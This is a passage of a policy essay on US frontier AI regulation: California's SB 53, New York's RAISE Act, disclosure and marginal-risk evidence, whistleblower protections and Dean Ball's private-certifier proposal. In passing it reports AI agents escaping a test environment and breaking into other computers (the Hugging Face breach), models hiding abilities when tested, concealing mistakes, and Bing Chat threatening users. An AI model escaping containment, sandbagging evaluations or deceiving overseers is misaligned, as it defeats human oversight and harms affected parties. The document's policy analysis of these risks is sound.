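By June 2026, Ball wanted Congress to turn SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois into federal law. Wiener wanted this too, and had told a Washington conference in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The two had taken opposite sides on SB 1047.

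SB 53 avoids much of what Ball disliked about the older act. A court would compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, so juries would not have to invent a standard of reasonable care. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball calls the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the best available starting point for safety standards, and he expects the companies to improve them as they gain experience. A duty to publish also commits the state to less than licensing would, which fits his concern that early rules are hard to undo.

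SB 53 also partly addresses his objection to states making national policy. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and companies can then follow the federal rule instead. The act overrides city and county rules on the subject adopted since the start of 2025.

Ball criticized officials and their allies who treated state transparency laws as a greater threat than catastrophic risk. He recalled a leaked draft of an executive order that dismissed that risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". But he called the laws only "an okay start", because readers cannot tell from a published document whether the company follows it, or what happens inside the company as AI takes over more of the research. He wrote this shortly before he joined OpenAI.

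Chilson opposed SB 53 because he thought it would do little about risks he considered small. The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to call the risks small, but it gives some support to his doubts about the act, since the law did not bring it to light. He also complained that the act spares small firms. Legislators partly acknowledged this point in the act's findings, where they wrote that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

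Thierer disagrees mainly about who should legislate, and wants Congress to do it rather than the states. OpenAI's earlier position is harder to classify. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company warned Newsom about the cost of conflicting rules in an August 2025 letter that did not name SB 53.

Some of the act's supporters consider it too weak. The California Legislature lists the advocacy group Encode as one of the act's three sponsors. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them.

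### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The two laws are now very similar.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Author | State Senator Scott Wiener | Assemblymember Alex Bores |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and review it every year | Developers must publish one and update it periodically |
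| Incidents that developers must report | Critical safety incidents, in four categories | The same, with an identical definition |

Arnold and Llerena found that Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition. A company that can avoid telling California about a breach like the one at Hugging Face can therefore probably avoid telling the other two states. Using the same rules saves companies money, but it also leaves the same gap in all three states' disclosure requirements.

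### The first year

How much SB 53 has changed what companies publish is unclear. The three leading developers have public frameworks, but legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that the major companies were already publishing such documents voluntarily. The clearest change for these companies is that the law now requires them to follow their frameworks. Ball assumes they also keep more detailed and candid versions in private.

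No public record shows how many incidents companies have reported. California exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. The office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no totals. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark does not show that any company broke the law, but if the chair of the responsible committee cannot tell, the act has so far done little to inform legislators about compliance.

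The first prominent accusation came from a nongovernmental watchdog group, the Midas Project. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the group claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the wording.

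This dispute suggests that outsiders can partly check the disclosures. The framework was specific enough for a small group to make a precise accusation within weeks of the law taking effect, but not clear enough to establish whether the accusation was correct. The company wrote the framework and benefits from a loose reading of it. A court could decide what the words mean, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

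Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach over the summer, and in November he sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only "partial or vague" alignment. The score has limited use for anyone who does not accept those principles, and it covers the statute rather than any company's framework.

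Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favourable. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment calls SB 53 a critical first step. Yet more than a year after Newsom signed it, they still list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California has to make, and they want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (Ball advised on the report, and one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.)

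Pressure to amend the act grew after the breach. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing. Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend ways for outsiders to verify the frameworks and ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He published the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, but neither they nor the duties OpenAI requested are law yet.

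### Who should write the standard

An obvious objection to SB 53 is that it holds companies to rules they wrote themselves. A company with a demanding framework can break the law by falling slightly short of it, while a rival that promised almost nothing complies easily. The duty to follow the framework also gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace firm commitments with vague ones.

Ball concedes that a similar objection to his own proposal for private auditors is legitimate. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to attempt one, and that only experience with real systems will improve it. He adds that time is short, so policy has to start from what already exists. Federal policy in mid-2026 gave him some support. He wrote that officials were holding back new models but could not say what would make a model safe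 enough to release.

This is a good argument for letting companies write the first draft, but a weaker one for letting them decide how precise it must be. A legislature that cannot say which safeguards work can still require each company to state what result would make it delay a release, who checks that result, and what happens if the check fails. Those requirements would have made the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to resolve, while leaving the choice of safeguards to the company.

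Newsom's advisers want to go further, recommending that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If Ball is right about how little anyone knows, the first baseline will contain mistakes, and the state will need a quick way to correct them. SB 53 provides only for a yearly recommendation to the legislature, limited to the definitions of who must comply.

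## Disclosure as evidence-gathering before binding rules

Legislators could also use the information that companies publish under laws like SB 53 to judge whether they need stricter rules. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several evidence-seeking policies, which are measures that governments adopt mainly to learn more about AI's risks. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right.

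The argument starts from disagreement among experts. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on frontier models. Their Joint California Policy Working Group published its findings in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, adopt an international panel's division of AI's risks by strength of evidence. Scams and biased outputs have clearly caused harm. For AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, the evidence was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause harm on a societal scale within months. (The incidents of 2026 have since made the evidence on hacking much stronger.)

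Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates cannot settle this disagreement. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, and poker players can calculate odds because the game has exact rules. AI catastrophe has neither similar past events nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

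Narayanan and Kapoor list disclosure among the measures that help whichever forecast about AI proves right. If the danger is real, governments get an earlier warning, and if it is small, they have better grounds for leaving the industry alone. Because Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on contested beliefs, they want governments to seek this information now.

This is a good argument for requiring disclosure now, but it supports postponing other rules only if waiting is fairly safe. The international panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

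### What governments would collect

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how criminals and other hostile users use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it depends on what journalists choose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge other AI policies partly by the evidence those policies produce. For example, open-weight models let more researchers study the risks, but a company can monitor use more easily if it keeps its model on its own servers.

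The working group neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It recommended disclosure about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the models. It also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid the research needed to find dangerous flaws.

The group suggested combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It advised states to start with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that useful reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and to consider letting an agency widen the definition later. SB 53 has a narrow definition, but no agency can widen it.

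Collecting evidence can be expensive. The working group cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although it expects the benefits to be far larger. It also notes that people often don't report adverse reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it.

### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the harm that AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Information about biological weapons was available online long before chatbots, so a chatbot that repeats it may add little danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also find the concept useful because researchers can learn from it what kind of evidence policymakers want.

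To measure marginal risk, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who do not. Suppose they recruit 200 volunteers with basic biology training and ask them to perform a harmless laboratory task that resembles a difficult step in making a pathogen. They randomly assign half to work with the internet and textbooks, and give the other half an AI model as well. If 10 of the 100 people in the first group succeed and 25 in the second, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

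Tests of a model alone cannot show how much further a beginner would get with it than with a search engine. The working group cites a result in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but this shows only that the model had extensive knowledge.

Even a good trial measures ability rather than harm. To estimate harm, a government would also need to know how many people try to misuse a model, how often its safeguards stop them, and whether they could get the necessary materials. AI companies have much of the information on the first two, at least for models that run on their own servers.

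The result also depends on the baseline. A new model may add little to what last year's model could do but a lot to what people could do in 2020. If each model's risk is measured against its predecessor's, a large danger can build up without any single model appearing to add much. A law based on marginal risk therefore has to set a fixed baseline.

The concept of marginal risk is much less useful for thinking about loss of control. Search engines do not deceive their developers or try to avoid being shut down, so nearly all of this risk is new, and calling it marginal does not help anyone estimate its size.

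### What companies publish voluntarily

The best evidence on what companies disclose without much legal pressure is an annual index that Kapoor helps produce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it.

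The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. They searched public documents for information on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more.

The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

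IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle. The results on safety were uneven:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable or needs extra precautions | 7 |
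| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |
| Detailed statistics on the amount of use | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. Good results on capability tests attract customers, while published risks could help someone sue the company. As a result, the information companies leave out is often what a government would need to estimate marginal risk. Anthropic has disclosed more than most by publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations, but even Anthropic did not give detailed figures for total use.

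IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list. The score is weaker evidence of what this would cost a frontier developer, since IBM estimates that its model cost $10 million to build, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The index covers models from before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging whether the law has made companies more open.

### Does waiting for evidence favour the companies?

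In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan and Li, called for evidence-based AI policy, in which policymakers would adopt "highly committal" measures only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that such a standard can delay action and prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

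Casper and colleagues' main concern is that AI companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies can also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure rewards companies for withholding evidence or not recording it.

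Past experience can also be a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Tobacco companies deliberately used scientific uncertainty by funding research and publicity that made the dangers of smoking seem unsettled.

Casper and colleagues add that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. These ties are a good reason to examine the authors' judgement more carefully, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

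Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposed objectives include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency and incident reporting before the risks are settled, so the two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. The criticism applies better to Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Since companies hold much of the relevant data, his condition could be very hard to meet without new disclosure rules.

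The working group's report partly answers the criticism too. Although Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, the report counts history, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so governments need not wait for a disaster. It discusses the tobacco industry at length and concludes that outsiders must be able to check companies' claims.

Its comparison with climate change is less convincing. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, and a British government review could use economic models to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of inaction. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe. More disclosure may produce better data on misuse but still no reliable forecast of loss of control.

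Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of some process rules. Their claim that registration would involve little more than paperwork is plausible, but they would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with its competitors'. A company could then lose a lawsuit because its precautions fell short of its rivals', even if no statute required those precautions. That would revive some of the uncertainty about reasonable care that Ball disliked in SB 1047.

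### The missing trigger

If disclosure is supposed to come before binding rules, someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to justify them. Otherwise, officials who doubt the danger can always ask for another study, and those who fear it can treat any worrying result as sufficient.

The main proposals leave this decision for later. The working group asks for "a concrete plan of action" for using disclosed information but leaves governments to write it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, but they don't tie a change to a particular result. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise and legal powers now and regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". They warn that it may be too late to start preparing once the risks are unmistakable.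 Preparation would help a government act quickly, but officials could still disagree about whether the need was clear.

Bommasani and colleagues come closest to a solution in a 2024 article, where they call for a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues object that this proposal is too vague to use because it is unclear what would count as completing the blueprint.

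Some companies have been more specific. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. That May, the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. However, a company can change its own policy more easily than a legislature can change a statute.

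Congress could write a disclosure law under which test results trigger binding rules. For example, it could require each frontier developer to pay for the laboratory trial described above before releasing a new model, with CAISI choosing the testers. If the model raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over a fixed set of older tools, the developer would have to limit access to its most sensitive biological abilities to verified customers and protect its weights to a set standard. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would reduce Ball's worry about locking in a bad rule.

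The model in the earlier example raised the success rate by 15 points, so the rule would apply. If only 18 people in the AI group had succeeded, against the same 10 in the other group, the measured increase would be 8 points, just below the trigger. But with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) would run from about −2 to 18 points.

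Congress would have to decide in advance what to do with such a result. The developer would face no new duties if the government had to show an increase of at least 10 points, but it would face them if it had to rule out an increase that large. Anthropic effectively placed the burden of proof on itself with Claude Opus 4. Writers who think catastrophe unlikely would presumably want the government to bear it. A larger trial would narrow the range but cost more.

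The trial would have other weaknesses. The working group notes that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so a model might hide some of its abilities. A reassuring result would then be weaker evidence than an alarming one. Test results also arrive only after training, too late to prevent a theft or loss of control while it is under way.

For loss of control, the trigger could instead be an event. A law might require an outside investigation, with full access to the company's records, whenever an AI agent leaves its test environment without permission and breaks into someone else's computers. The Hugging Face breach would have met this condition even though nobody was hurt.

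People could accept a finding and still disagree about how to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the risk of biological weapons is real, but they think defences such as restricting dangerous materials would work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also oppose most attempts to limit access to powerful models. They could therefore accept that a model had raised the success rate by 15 points and still prefer stronger controls on laboratory materials to restrictions on the model.

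## Whistleblower protections for AI company staff

A company's employees are often the only people who can tell whether its safety disclosures are true. They may know that a manager cancelled a promised test, or that an AI agent got out of its test environment months before the public heard about it. Whistleblower protections forbid employers to punish staff for reporting such things, and usually let employees sue if they are dismissed or demoted for it.

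### The gap in ordinary law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. This leaves a large gap in AI because few laws govern how companies train and test their models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general statute covers employees in every industry, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company is about to let a new model monitor its security, although tests suggest the model conceals its mistakes. If no law forbids this and the company fires her for warning the state, the general statute does not protect her. New York's law might, since it also covers serious dangers to public health and safety, even when only one person is at risk.

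Contracts can also silence people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover risky conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and tolerate open criticism that reveals no trade secrets.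 They also wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 grants some of these protections. Its strongest are for "covered employees", which the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not use punishment or contracts to stop them from reporting a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules or, even if the company has broken no law, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and may make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate.

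It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include most people whose work relates to safety, or only the few who deal with catastrophic risks. The whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. So on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security would be covered.

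Employees outside this group can still report violations of SB 53 under the general statute, so their protection depends on what their company has promised. If a company commits in its framework to outside testing before each release and a manager skips it, any employee can report the violation. If the company states only that it considers outside testing, skipping it breaks no rule, so there is no violation for employees to report or for the state to penalize. A covered employee could still report the danger, but only with reasonable cause to believe that it met the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

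Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. LawAI warns that companies could often work out who made a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid them to try. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but they can sue over retaliation only if the report met the stricter test of reasonable cause.

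In court, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters because employers rarely admit why they fired someone. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state's fine is much weaker. LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

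### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with senators from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

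In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and examine its wording in detail. The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects.

| | SB 53, with California's general statute | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees; only covered employees can report dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
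| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks above the casualty or damage threshold | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Violations | Any law, including SB 53 | Federal law related to AI |
| Whom they can tell outside the company | The attorney general and federal authorities; other government agencies about violations | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, and members and committees of Congress |
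| What a court can award | Damages, legal fees and emergency orders | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

The bill would also bar contracts that make employees give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration. Its main weakness is the condition that the company "failed to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition. An employer could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a memo, and argue that the employee had no right to go to the government.

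Grassley's bill covers only violations of federal law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 itself would need California's protections. That could change if Congress adopts the frontier rules in a House package that began in June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The office of Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, says the package would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Grassley's bill would then protect people who reported violations of those rules. If Congress displaced the state laws without protecting employees, staff could have less protection than they do now.

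### Why optimist writers can accept it

Ball, Narayanan, Kapoor and Chilson all endorse whistleblower protection in some form. It fits their other views well because it doesn't ban products, delay releases or require an agency to decide whether a model is safe. Courts do have to settle disputes, but they usually have to decide mainly why a company punished an employee, as they already do in ordinary employment cases. Ball's worry about juries inventing a standard of care applies here only when a court has to judge whether an employee's fear of catastrophe was reasonable.

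Protection also helps with Ball's complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its published framework, since employees often can.

Chilson feared that staff could use temporary court orders under SB 53 to block ordinary layoffs. A court can issue such an order if shown reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act's whistleblower rules. It must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The act partly addresses Chilson's concern by letting a company dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the claim, but a company that happened to include a whistleblower in a large layoff might still have to defend the decision in court.

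The measure imposes little burden partly because it does not require anyone to act on a report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The engineer in the earlier example might keep her job while the company went ahead with the model as planned.

### What employees uncover

The best-known evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first revealed each one. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that investigates such fraud. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure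 or had their duties changed significantly.

The study also suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Because this only compares industries, other features of health care may explain some of the difference. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden.

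Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward, and this system would be hard to copy for AI safety. The reward comes out of money that the government recovers, and it would recover none from a dangerous but legal training run. California could instead share its fines for violations of SB 53, but these are capped at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

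The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud, shows how much the definitions matter. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers contractors' employees.

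### Who and what the protections miss

Late changes to California's SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes amendments that narrowed eligibility. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to find a danger lack these protections if they report it.

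Grassley's bill would cover contractors but probably not the staff of independent groups that test models before release. These researchers may learn that a company has reported only the flattering results. The company does not employ them, but it can retaliate by ending their organisation's access to its models.

Reporting a danger may also mean revealing trade secrets, such as a company's test results or training methods. California's general statute does not protect employees who reveal trade secrets, but SB 53's section on covered employees has no such exception. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It may not protect someone who reports a danger that is still legal.

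SB 53 may not cover work for the federal government. The act excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, the contract prevails. If a developer built a model for a classified project under a contract that barred staff from talking to state officials, an employee could not rely on SB 53 to report a danger to the attorney general. She could still approach a "federal authority", but LawAI notes that the act does not define this term, which may not include members of Congress.

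Many employees also see only part of a system. One engineer might notice strange messages between AI agents while another knows that a monitoring tool has failed. Neither would necessarily have reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 lives were at risk, although together they might. They can share what they know, but within the company, SB 53's main section protects only reports to a superior or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Public warnings get no explicit protection, even when the danger is imminent.

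### Reports and lawsuits in 2026

Nobody outside the government can tell how often employees have used SB 53's protections. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general's anonymized yearly summaries do not begin until 2027.

One prominent lawsuit under California whistleblower law concerns events from before SB 53 took effect. In June 2026, Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX. He alleges that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present safety concerns to the company's leaders. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes his claim that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts. The companies did not immediately respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. Kim has a good legal reason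 to describe the danger in terms of unlawful acts, because the state's general whistleblower statute protects reports of illegality but not reports of danger alone.

An OpenAI case from January shows how hard it is to prove an employer's motive for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

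The warning that drew the most attention was made publicly rather than through a protected channel. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry. Members of both parties responded by calling for new rules, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A general warning like this needs less protection than a leak of test results, but it gives investigators less to check.

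State officials have started asking for that kind of evidence. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes how New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office also said the company had not answered its detailed questions about similar incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. An OpenAI employee who reasonably believes this and sends Bonta evidence would be reporting a violation of law, so the general statute should protect her even if she has no safety duties, provided she reveals no trade secrets.

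## Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private certifiers and a liability shield

Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, the government would license private certifiers to write safety standards for AI developers and inspect the companies every year to check that they met them. Joining would be voluntary, but companies that joined would get a safe harbor from many lawsuits. Ball developed the proposal as a fellow at Fathom, more than a year before he joined OpenAI, which could have claimed this protection under the proposal. Later bills call these private certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs).

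### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his design from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and from Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They published a first version as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies know too little to turn a goal like "safe AI" into workable technical requirements, so governments usually leave the details to industry bodies. They also object that many of those details involve value judgments, such as how much risk the public should bear in return for faster progress, and that voters have no control over industry bodies.

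Hadfield and Clark want governments to set required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from a private regulator. Companies could choose their regulator and switch. A regulator would need a government licence, which it would keep only if its methods achieved those outcomes. In theory, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency.

To guard against biological weapons, for example, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only testers whose work justified high confidence that a model did not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would re-examine testers often, especially at first. Hadfield and Clark hope guaranteed demand would attract investment in better tests, which they doubt governments could develop themselves.

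Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this could fail, and cite two past failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave good ratings to bad debt while the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the safety work it left to others. Hadfield and Clark add that an industry with two or three companies may be too small to support several competing regulators, which could be a serious problem for frontier AI.

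Their system also depends on the government forcing companies to use a regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, likewise assumes a government strong enough to make every company do so. Ball's main change was to make the system voluntary and reward companies for joining.

### How the system would work

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license the certifiers. A federal commission might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and members appointed by the president and Congress. It would look for certifiers with technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, or capping the proportion who have worked in the industry.

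Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that wanted to join would pick a certifier, which would audit it once a year. The developer would have the safe harbor as long as it stayed certified.

A certified developer would lose the safe harbor if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, but would keep it if it had been merely negligent. The certifier could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke the standards. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every company that certifier had certified would lose protection.

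Ball also gives the government less control over the goals than Hadfield and Clark do. His commission would have no broad rulemaking power. Once there was enough data, lawmakers could set targets for certifiers, such as a maximum number of incidents that injured people or damaged property. Until then, private organisations would decide what level of safety is acceptable, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to the government.

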